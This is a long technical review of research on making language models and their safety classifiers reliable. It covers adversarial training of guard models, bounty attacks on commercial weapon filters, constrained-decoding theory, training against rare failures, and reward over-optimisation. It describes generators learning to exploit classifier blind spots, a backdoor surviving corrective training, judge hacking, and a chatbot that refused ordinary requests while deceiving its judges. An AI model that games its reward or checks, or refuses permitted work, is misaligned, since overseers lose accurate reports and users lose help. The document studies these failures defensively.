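- In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 59.9% and the version with 8 billion scored 48.4%.
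- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the middle one was generally the hardest to fool.

Size did help once adversarial training began. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model and added 200 new examples to the training pool. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, though each round took more computation. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that the computation needed to get the success rate below 10% grows as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much.

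These results support Redwood's view that a larger classifier, retrained more often, would have learned more from its examples. They also support its suspicion about telltale signs. The larger models kept most of their resistance when Howe and colleagues inserted the string nine-tenths of the way through the message instead of at the end, but no model resisted reliably when they moved it to the beginning. At any given size, the attacks succeeded more often if attacker and defender both doubled their computation.

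Retraining against changing attacks also helps modern guard models. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3Guard on new attacks that an automated attacker had adapted to the guard's current weaknesses. They also disguised harmless requests in the same ways, so that the guard could not simply learn to reject anything disguised. The guard recognised 95.0% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 89.6% for a version trained on the same amount of data from a single fixed set of attacks.

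Qi and colleagues kept some families of attacks out of training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26% as training went on, compared with 49% for a guard trained against a fixed pool of attack strategies. This is better evidence of general robustness than Redwood had, but about a quarter of unfamiliar attacks still worked. Ordinary test scores can hide this kind of weakness. All ten guard models in the 2025 comparison did worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but lost 57.2 points on the new prompts.

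### A filter in commercial use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the longest attack tests, on filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic trained partly on automatically generated attacks. The company then offered rewards for defeating it, and participants spent about 4,700 hours trying.

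*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that reads each response together with the request. It combines a separate classifier with a detector that needs little compute because it uses the guarded model's internal activity. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. On real traffic, the filter would have refused 0.05% of requests.

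The 30 hours for Anthropic's filter is about 70 times as long as the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed, but the two tests had different criteria for a successful attack. One ambiguous sentence was enough to defeat Redwood's filter, while an attack on Anthropic's counted as serious only if the same strategy produced detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

Cunningham and colleagues call the newest system the most robust they tested, with one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts compared with five in 569,000 for its predecessor. These are too few vulnerabilities to show reliably that the newest system is better. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, the chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts would be 48%. Attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from earlier failures, so applying the rule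 of three to these counts would not guarantee robustness. Experts working outside the reward programme found strategies that defeated the predecessor on a wide range of questions, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

### Failures that require skill

Redwood also wanted to change the task, because using a larger model to fix a classifier's misunderstandings would teach researchers little about alignment. Redwood worries most about catastrophes that require great skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre where it runs and sending its operators false readings. It calls these competent catastrophes, and argues that they should in one sense be easy to avoid, because the system only has to refrain from them.

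Redwood proposed studying something similar with stories by training a generator instead of a filter and counting only injuries that the completion describes vividly. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could write a vivid injury only by accident. A generator that did fail would need to have learned something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to avoid them.

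This reversed the position Redwood Research took in its May announcement, that training a generator would only save the computation spent on repeated sampling. Redwood had argued that ordinary reinforcement learning could make the generator 99.9% reliable, and that a classifier built into it could catch the remaining failures for about 0.1% extra computation. The competent-catastrophe argument gives a different reason to train the generator, which is that its failures, unlike a classifier's, depend on what it does and not on what it recognises.

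The exploding-eyes snippet shows why the narrower definition would not be enough by itself, because the classifier missed the injury even though it was very vivid. If the product were a generator, an attacker could choose only the prompt and would have to get the generator to write such a sentence.

Even with both changes, the failures would still be unintentional, which Christiano had considered the deepest difference from the real problem. Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that a narrow definition of injury would still not require coherent, deliberate action, and said that the task would need further changes. In Anthropic's tests, the harmful intention is still the attacker's rather than the model's, but the tests come closer to the real problem in one respect, because an attack succeeds only if the guarded model can give detailed help. Two disguises that got past an earlier filter also reduced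 the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The attacker therefore needs a disguise that gets past the filter but leaves the model able to do the work.

It is also doubtful that a model able to avoid a behaviour will learn to avoid it everywhere. Canale planted a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes when the training left the trigger out. This fits Redwood's claim that a capable model can easily stop doing something once training covers the right situation, but someone still has to find that situation.

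## Can training alone guarantee "never"?

Standard fine-tuning can make an output extremely unlikely, but it cannot reduce its probability to zero. A filter on the finished generator can guarantee that no output breaks a rule, though only the rule that the filter checks. In practice, a more pressing problem is that reinforcement learning slows once failures are rare, because the generator hardly ever produces one to learn from.

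### The ideal generator

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, looked for a generator that always satisfies a rule and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. (They are not the group that developed TARS.) They write a(y) for the probability that the base generator gives to an output y, and b(y) for a check that equals 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Their target is

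g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

where Z is the share of the base generator's outputs that pass the check. This is the filtered distribution in different notation, the closest distribution to the original that never fails the check.

Rejection sampling from the base generator already draws samples from g. It is harder to say whether a model can learn to sample from g directly, one token at a time, without discarding any outputs.

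### Why fine-tuning never reaches zero

A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model uses exponentials to convert token scores into probabilities. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token keeps some probability. If a forbidden token has a single competitor, its score must be about 28 points below the competitor's for its probability to fall to one in a trillion. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot fully eliminate anything the base generator could write, whether the developer uses imitation, PPO or direct preference optimization (a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs).

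A nonzero probability would matter little if it were 10⁻³⁰ for every violation, because nobody would ever see one. But fine-tuning does not guarantee that every violation becomes that unlikely. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which sets the probability of the others to zero. This cut-off depends only on probability, so it removes unusual harmless words and keeps violations that are likely continuations.

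### What goes wrong with blocking words

An alternative is to block the forbidden token by setting its probability to zero at every step and rescaling the other probabilities. The generator is then guaranteed never to write that token, but its other choices no longer match g.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". A generator with distribution g would less often begin sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, because many such sentences lead to the forbidden word. A generator with the token blocked begins them as often as before but has to end them differently.

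Suppose a generator begins half its stories in a swamp and half in a town. Of the swamp stories, 90% contain a warning about malaria and 10% contain a warning about flooding. The town stories never mention malaria.

| Story | Base generator | "Malaria" blocked | Filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamp, malaria | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Swamp, flooding | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Town | 50% | 50% | 91% |

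Blocking the word makes floods in the swamp ten times as common. The resulting distribution diverges from the base generator by 1.15 nats, compared with 0.60 for the filtered distribution.

To match g, the generator has to look ahead. Let S(text) be the probability that the base generator, continuing from some text, will finish with an acceptable output. Then

g(next token | text) = a(next token | text) · S(text + next token) / S(text)

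In the example, S is 0.1 after a swamp opening, 1 after a town opening and 0.55 before the story begins. The probability of a swamp opening should therefore be 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55, or 9%. Blocking a token removes only continuations for which S has already fallen to zero.

The distortion can make outputs worse. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B translate 1,034 questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. When they blocked every token that would have made the query ungrammatical, 52.5% of the queries returned the right answer, compared with 57.8% when they sampled exactly from the filtered distribution. Blocking can also prevent a generator from ever completing a valid output, for instance by letting it open bracket after bracket.

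Their exact sampler needs fewer draws than ordinary rejection sampling because it records each invalid beginning it finds and subtracts that beginning's probability from later draws. It needed 1.11 draws per SQL query, compared with 2.06. On a harder task, writing XML test files, it produced 100 valid files in 440 attempts, while ordinary rejection sampling failed to produce 100 in 2,000.

The saving depends on a fast program that can tell whether a partial output can still be completed correctly. Parys and colleagues also found that the method struggles when invalid outputs share no common beginnings, because each rejection then rules out very little. Injuries in stories are probably such a case, because almost any half-finished sentence can still end harmlessly and a stabbing can be worded in countless ways. The record of invalid beginnings also applies only to a single prompt, so it would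 help little with new ones.

Another approach estimates S with a simpler model trained to imitate the generator, such as a hidden Markov model, which summarises the text so far in a limited number of states. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes how such a model can steer a language model towards outputs guaranteed to satisfy a logical condition. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves such a guarantee for rules that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads text from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, which is enough to look for a list of banned phrases. Poor estimates of S distort only the choice among permitted outputs. Every output the method returns still obeys the rule, because any token that would complete a violation gets probability zero at the final step.

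A developer can therefore, without training the generator, guarantee that it never produces a banned phrase. But finite automata cannot describe the grammar of most programming languages, let alone define what counts as an injury.

### The impossibility theorem

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can produce an efficient token-by-token generator for g in every case. Efficient here means running in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely accepted conjecture that for some problems, a solution can be checked quickly but no method can quickly decide whether one exists.

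**Theorem 1.** If P ≠ NP, there is an efficient generator a and an efficient check b such that no efficient token-by-token generator has the distribution g.

The proof uses logic puzzles. A puzzle lists some conditions on variables that can be true or false, and a solution has to satisfy them all. One small puzzle has these two conditions:

- x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true
- x₁ is false, or x₃ is false

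Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false solves the puzzle. Making only x₂ true does not, because that breaks the first condition. Checking a proposed solution is easy even for a huge puzzle, but if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always tell whether a puzzle has a solution.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Let the base generator write puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution that may be wrong.
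2. Let b accept an output only if the solution is correct. The distribution g then contains only correctly solved puzzles.
3. Suppose an efficient generator had this distribution. It could never begin an output with an unsolvable puzzle, because no correct solution could follow.
4. Give this generator any puzzle and calculate the probability that it would write that puzzle as the start of an output. The answer is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the calculation would be an efficient test for solvability, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

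As with the swamp, the difficulty is that while writing the first half of the text, the generator has to determine whether the second half can end acceptably.

Under a strict reading, the theorem is trivial for a softmax generator, which can never match the zeros in g. The proof is more interesting because it also covers efficient generators that can block tokens outright.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove a related result for a very simple rule, which requires an output to have a certain length. In their example, a generator writes a random proposed solution to a fixed puzzle, stops immediately if the solution is correct, and otherwise adds one more symbol before stopping. The output has the shorter length only when the solution is correct, so calculating Z exactly for that length requires counting the puzzle's solutions, which is at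 least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

Some cases are easy. If the rule only fixes how the output begins, the developer can supply that beginning and let the generator continue. If the generator has limited memory, like older models that predicted each word from the previous few, an algorithm can combine it exactly with a rule about which words may appear. Modern language models use the whole preceding text, so this method doesn't work for them.

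### What the theorem leaves open

For some generators and some rules, the theorem rules out combining perfect obedience with exact preservation of everything else. A trained generator can still obey the rule perfectly, for example by always writing the same harmless sentence. The theorem also sets no limit on how close a trained generator can come to g, and Kim and colleagues go on to train approximations.

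The theorem also relies on puzzles designed to be hard, and it concerns how computation grows with text length. Neither seems very relevant to a ban on injuries in single sentences. A story generator rarely reaches a point where every continuation injures someone. To match g exactly, it would still have to compute how likely each opening is to lead to an injury, but a small error in that probability would only make some harmless sentences slightly too common or too rare.

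The theorem is therefore a weak reason for pessimism about training. A stronger reason is that a developer cannot practically verify that a trained generator's violations are negligible on every prompt, whereas a check on each output works regardless of how well the training went.

### Train first, then filter

Kim and colleagues combine training with repeated sampling in a method called GUARD, which is unrelated to the guard models described earlier. The developer trains a generator a′ to approximate g, then samples from a′ until an output passes the check b, so every output the system returns passes. The resulting distribution is g′, and A is the share of outputs from a′ that pass.

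**Theorem 2.** KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + ln(1/A)

This is the identity for filters given earlier, applied to the trained generator. For any output that passes, g′(y) = a′(y)/A, so

ln( g(y) / a′(y) ) = ln( g(y) / g′(y) ) + ln(1/A)

Averaging both sides over g gives the theorem.

The left side measures how far the trained generator is from the target. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second reflects how often outputs are rejected. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the left side lowers the upper bound on each.

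Suppose training brings the generator to within 0.2 nats of the target. A bound that Lee and colleagues also proved then guarantees that at least e^(−0.2), or 82%, of its outputs pass, so the system needs at most 1.22 draws per output on average. If exactly 82% pass, rejections account for the whole 0.2 nats, and the filtered outputs follow g exactly. If 90% pass, rejections account for 0.105 nats, and the other 0.095 is a distortion of style that the filter cannot remove. With no training, a′ is the base generator and the filtered outputs have no distortion, but sampling may be very slow.

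Kim and colleagues train a′ with distributional policy gradient. The current generator produces some outputs, and the training program raises the log-probability of each in proportion to g(y)/a′(y). This weight is zero for outputs that fail the check. Among those that pass, it is largest for the ones a′ produces too rarely. Calculating g requires Z, which is unknown, so the program keeps a running estimate of it.

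Imitating filtered outputs from the base generator reduces the same divergence, KL(g ‖ a′), but yields few examples if only one output in 400 passes. Distributional policy gradient instead samples from the generator being trained, whose outputs pass more often as it improves. To avoid a slow start, the team first prompted the base generator to follow the rule, then fine-tuned on the outputs that passed.

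### How well the combination worked

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small language model, had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". The base generator succeeded about 0.23% of the time and the trained one 41.6%. After filtering, the trained generator's divergence from g was 0.633 nats. The experiment also tested a crude sampler that forced the word in as the last token if it had not already appeared. This also satisfied the rule every time, but its divergence from g was 6.06 nats.

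Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the outputs were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. In g and in the trained generator's outputs, the word appeared fairly evenly throughout the text.

The second experiment is closer to Redwood's because it used a learned classifier to determine which outputs were acceptable. A version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to continue an unhappy opening so that the last sentence scored above 0.98 for positive emotion. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

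A developer can reduce the remaining distortion by sampling more. In one test with the "amazing" rule, a stricter form of rejection sampling halved a rough measure of the distortion with 1.36 times as much sampling, and reduced it to a tenth with almost 10 times as much.

Both experiments required something that the base generator rarely did, whereas with a prohibition, most of its outputs usually comply already. Redwood's filter accepted one sentence for every two to two and a half generated, so even perfect training would have saved at most one and a half sentences per output. The "amazing" experiment used 800,000 samples for training and saved about 433 draws per output, so it would make up for those samples after some 1,850 outputs. At Redwood's rates, that would take more than half a million outputs, and the training might also distort the style. Kim and colleagues agree that training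 is unnecessary when the base generator passes often enough. For a prohibition, combining training with a filter makes most sense on hard prompts, where nearly every natural continuation breaks the rule.

### The guarantee covers only the check

GUARD guarantees b(y) = 1. In the second experiment, this means that a classifier gave the last sentence a score above 0.98, so a story can pass without having a happy ending. One accepted story is about a badly behaved boy called Mike, but it ends with a cheerful sentence about a gift that has made a huge difference to the narrator's son, which hardly resolves Mike's story.

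If the check is an injury classifier, any injury it misses would pass. The sentence in which a man's eyes explode scored below Redwood's threshold, so a "guaranteed" generator could still write it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the design of an accurate check to others. Their suggestion that GUARD could ensure compliance with ethical guidelines is therefore too optimistic for any guideline that only a fallible model can check.

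The guarantee also requires the system to return nothing if every output fails the classifier, as Redwood's system did after 100 rejections. A product that had to return its best attempt would lose the guarantee where it matters most, on prompts for which the classifier rejects every attempt.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Training is still useful with a filter, since a generator that seldom attempts a violation gives the filter fewer chances to miss one. But reinforcement learning becomes inefficient as failures become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the generator writes it. Otherwise, the probability falls only if other outputs become more likely in its place or if the generator generalises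 from similar mistakes.

Suppose a generator breaks the rule 2.2 times in 100,000 outputs, the rate Redwood measured for its final filter. The classifier had missed those failures, so assume that a better judge now supplies the reward. A training run of 100,000 outputs would contain about two violations on average, and one run in nine would contain none.

In a simple model, progress slows as violations become rarer. Let a single score z control the probability p of a violation, and let the reward be 1 for a safe output and 0 for a violation. On average, each training step lowers z in proportion to p(1 − p). This reduces p by an amount roughly proportional to p², so 1/p grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Going from one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 therefore takes ten times as many steps as going from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times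 as many steps as the one before. Real generators have billions of parameters and can generalise, so the exact rate will differ, but the training signal still shrinks along with the failure rate.

### Training on the worst outcomes

An early response was to give bad outcomes more weight. In 2024, *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, replaced the average reward with conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst outcomes. If nine outputs score 1 and a tenth scores −5, the ordinary average is 0.4, but the average of the worst fifth is −2. A generator trained on the second number cannot offset a terrible output with many good ones.

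In each round, the training program generated a batch of outputs. It trained the generator on the whole batch at first, then gradually discarded more of the better outputs until only those with the lowest returns remained. If it had discarded the better outputs from the start, the generator would have had too few successes to learn what a good answer looks like.

The team tested GPT-2 on prompts taken from toxic comments, which it had to continue politely. On the worst prompts in one dataset, the average score for avoiding toxicity was 2.06, compared with 1.69 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a second dataset it was 2.83, compared with 2.56. These differences are several times larger than the variation between training runs. In a separate task with film reviews, fluency fell slightly: the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.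 GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in a single run.

The method worked where hostile prompts made failures common, but it cannot train on a failure that is missing from the batch. At 2.2 violations per 100,000 outputs, 99.8% of batches of 100 would contain none, and the "worst" outputs in those batches would just be the least good harmless ones. Dong and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

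### A second model that looks for failures

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by training another language model to produce the outputs that the generator should avoid. They call the method RePULSe. If p(y) is the generator's current probability of writing y, and r(y) is the reward, the second model aims for a distribution proportional to

p(y) · exp(−k · r(y))

This is the KL-regularised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed, and a larger k concentrates it on worse outputs. The factor p(y) keeps the search on failures that the generator might realistically produce, and away from random gibberish that scores badly. The target also changes as the generator improves, so the second model must keep finding new weaknesses.

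Each training step works as follows:

1. The second model writes several outputs for a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program weights each output by p(y) · exp(−k · r(y)), divided by the second model's own probability of writing it. This corrects for the second model's imperfect match to its target.
3. The program uses the weighted outputs to improve the second model and to lower the generator's log-probability of writing them.
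4. The generator also writes outputs of its own and receives an ordinary reinforcement learning update on them, which maintains its average performance.

In the simple model with a single score z, training to lower the log of the violation probability p reduces z by nearly the same amount at every step, however small p is. Each further tenfold reduction in p then takes about as long as the last, rather than ten times as long. This assumes the second model can always find the violation.

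The team first applied the ordinary reinforcement learning update to the failures as well, comparing each with the average failure. This made the better-than-average failures more likely, and the generator soon learned to write text that was bad but not the worst. The final method lowers the probability of every failure.

### Results with the second model

One experiment was small enough to calculate the failure rate exactly. DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a classifier rewarded non-toxic text. A completion counted as a failure if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the probability of failure fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. With the second model, it kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was nearly the same.

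Near the end of training, the generator was writing "member member" and "contributor contributor", and the second model was still pairing those words with vulgar ones. The repetition shows that the toxicity reward had little to do with good writing. With a strong penalty for drift, typical completions were "good man" and "college professor".

Zhao and colleagues then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if it scored below a very low reward threshold. For both models, their method gave a better trade-off between the rate of bad outputs and the average return (the reward minus the drift penalty), though for the smaller model this was true mainly at the lowest rates of bad outputs. One comparison method used the same extra loss but searched for failures among the generator's own outputs, much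 as risk-averse fine-tuning does. Searching with a second model gave better results, which suggests that the search itself makes a difference.

Models trained with RePULSe also seemed harder to attack. The team added a short string of computer-optimised text to each of ten harmful prompts, drew 1,000 outputs per prompt, and counted an attack as successful if even one output was bad. Fewer attacks succeeded against the RePULSe models, though ten prompts are too few to say much about robustness.

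These experiments were far too small to test for many nines of reliability. The evaluation of the larger model used 10,000 outputs per training run. By the rule of three, even a run with no failures would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. The experiments also used the reward model that supervised the training to identify bad outputs, so they did not measure violations that it fails to recognise.

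The second model roughly doubles the computation per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave the competing methods twice as many updates to keep the comparison fair. Their method still did better when training was nearly complete, but the competing methods did much better with weaker drift penalties, where training had further to go. A developer would therefore do best to add the search once ordinary training has stopped making much progress.

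It also creates a model that is deliberately bad at following the rule, which would be dangerous if it were highly capable and leaked. The most serious difficulty is that the second model has to find some failures before it can learn to find more. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the original generator is already well trained, because its bad outputs may be too rare for the second model to learn much from them.

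## Does the generator learn the rule, or learn what the classifier misses?

When developers train a generator on a classifier's score, compliance with the rule often rises with the score at first, then stalls or falls while the score keeps improving. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. In recent experiments with safety classifiers, the effect was mostly milder: violations became rarer overall, but the classifier missed a growing share of those that remained.

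### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a generator against a small model and tracked how the large model scored the generator's outputs.

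They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base generator, the large model's score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

With a larger β, the small model's errors dominate sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, and by 25 nats the generator is no better than at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

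Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the true score, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found no equally clean formula for the amount of data.

Those reward models scored general quality on a scale with no upper limit. A safety classifier's probability cannot go above 1, so the same curves may not apply. A small example shows what can happen instead.

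### How rare misses gain share

Suppose that, on a difficult prompt, 50% of the base generator's outputs are safe, 49% are violations that the classifier detects, and 1% are violations that it misses. The reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, so missed violations get the same reward as safe outputs. The table gives the optimum at two strengths of the drift penalty β.

| Training | Safe | Recognised violations | Missed violations | Accepted by the classifier | Share of violations missed |
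|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | 2% |
| β = 0.43 | 89.4% | 8.8% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 17% |
| β = 0.14 | 97.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 99.9% | 95% |

Missed violations have doubled, but real compliance has still risen from 50% to 98%, the most that training against this classifier can achieve.

Compliance falls at the optimum only if missed violations get a higher reward than safe outputs, which can easily happen once the reward includes helpfulness. Suppose the developer multiplies safety by helpfulness, the safe outputs are all bare refusals with a reward of 0.1, and the missed violations are detailed answers with a reward of 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimal generator writes a missed violation 98% of the time, and the classifier accepts more than 99% of its outputs.

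### Measurements with safety classifiers

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind THINKSAFE, looked for this effect in practice in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Their main classifier was Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability as its answer to a fixed question about a response. Before any training, they tried it on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev gave 30 of them at least a 93% probability of being safe. It never gave a safe response that high a probability of being harmful, so its confident errors were all of the kind that a generator could exploit.

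The team used GRPO to train two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two models that were not used in the reward, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also evaluated the outputs. A response counted as missed harm if one of these two models classified it as harmful but the training classifier accepted it with high confidence.

The table compares Llama's first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299, using two runs for each reward. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all responses to harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard supplied the labels for the first and last columns.

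| Reward | Harmful responses | Missed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Missed harm, by gpt-oss | Share of harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability of "safe" | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 14 → 18 |
| | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 | 13 → 32 |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 14 → 24 |
| | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 | 10 → 30 |
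| WildGuard's probability of "safe" | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 3 → 55 |
| | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 | 2 → 33 |

By Qwen3Guard's labels, the harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, on both chatbots, although the fall was statistically significant in only seven. In most of these runs, missed harm fell more slowly than the harm Jev recognised, so a developer who watched only the share of harm that Jev missed would have seen it rise and concluded that the generator was learning to evade Jev.

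The yes-or-no verdict did worse, and missed harm rose significantly in both runs. An ordinary safety test would not have revealed this, because the rate of harmful answers to HarmBench's harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, which looks like a modest success.

Lee, Moon and colleagues found that, under the yes-or-no reward, 92% of the groups of outputs for harmful prompts had identical rewards, which gave the generator nothing to learn from. When the reward was the classifier's probability instead, 70–75% of groups did. This helps to explain why the yes-or-no reward removed so little of the harm the classifier recognised, but it's less clear why the harm the classifier missed grew. The yes-or-no reward also accepted anything with an estimated probability of harm below 50%, a far looser threshold than the 0.2% or so in Redwood's filter. The experiment is therefore weak evidence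 against a strict yes-or-no reward, especially as the team tried the yes-or-no reward on only one chatbot.

### Checking with an outside judge

Developers detect over-optimisation by scoring the outputs with a judge not used in training. If the classifier's score rises and the judge's does not, the generator has probably learned what the classifier misses instead of the rule.

In the WildGuard runs, the measured change in missed harm depended heavily on the judge. Missed harm hardly changed by Qwen3Guard's labels, but it doubled in one run by gpt-oss's. Most of the responses that caused this increase combined a refusal with the content the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. In the earlier Qwen3Guard experiment, two outside judges had also disagreed about partly helpful answers.

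Human raters also found these disagreements hard to settle. Two people labelled 200 responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability. Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently accepted and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final label of "harmful". Judged by these labels, the outside judges' estimates of missed harm were seven to nine times too high. However, the raters often disagreed with each other, and they never both called a confidently accepted response harmful. They labelled responses only from the end of training, and none from the runs that used the yes-or-no verdict or WildGuard, so their labels can't confirm or refute the increases in the table.

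An outside judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to train smaller judges of general answer quality, then trained chatbots against those judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, they eventually gave the chatbots nearly perfect scores, while the scores from gpt-oss fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

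When the small judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss's scores kept rising along with theirs. But when the team read the most successful chatbot's answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and presenting the refusals in a way that deceived both judges. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rated its answers highly, and on a creative-writing benchmark this small chatbot beat the reference model about 90% of the time. Because gpt-oss had taught the small judges how to reason, it was a poor independent check, but GPT-4.1's mistake shows that an outside judge may not be enough either, so someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

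Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rewarded small models for solutions that a judge accepted without seeing the answer. The weakest judge from one model family accepted 68% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's solutions before training and 100% after, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the family's strongest judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

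Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model then rose by 5.4 points, a gain that no judge had produced, so the judge's errors had been holding this model back. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with perfect rewards, so some stalls that look like over-optimisation may come from a generator that can't learn the task in the time available.

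Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a test for whether training creates new exploits or only fails to remove old ones. They take the prompts for which training raised the reward and measure how often an outside judge considers the new answer an exploit. If this rate is higher than the rate among all answers, training is probably creating exploits. It was higher in several of their experiments with questions about images, where simple rules supplied the reward. Under a rule that favoured refusals, the outside judge called 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers exploits, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

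### Do the usual countermeasures work?

**A stronger KL penalty** keeps the generator closer to the base generator, which limits how far it can exploit the classifier. In the example with a yes-or-no reward, though, raising β leaves the ratio of missed violations to safe outputs at 1 to 50 and only preserves more of the violations that the classifier would have caught.

Experiments have also found little benefit from a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without it. Liu and colleagues could not prevent over-optimisation with it either. Lee, Moon and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger and halved the learning rate in two of their Llama runs with Jev's probability as the reward. Missed harm ended at 1.04% and 1.09%, against 0.54% and 1.30% in the ordinary runs, and the chatbots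 gave more harmful responses overall. They did somewhat better on answer quality against the original model.

**Several classifiers.** Averaging several classifiers, or using the most pessimistic score, should stop a generator from exploiting the errors of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early study of this approach. The improvement depends on how far the classifiers' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges:

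variance = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

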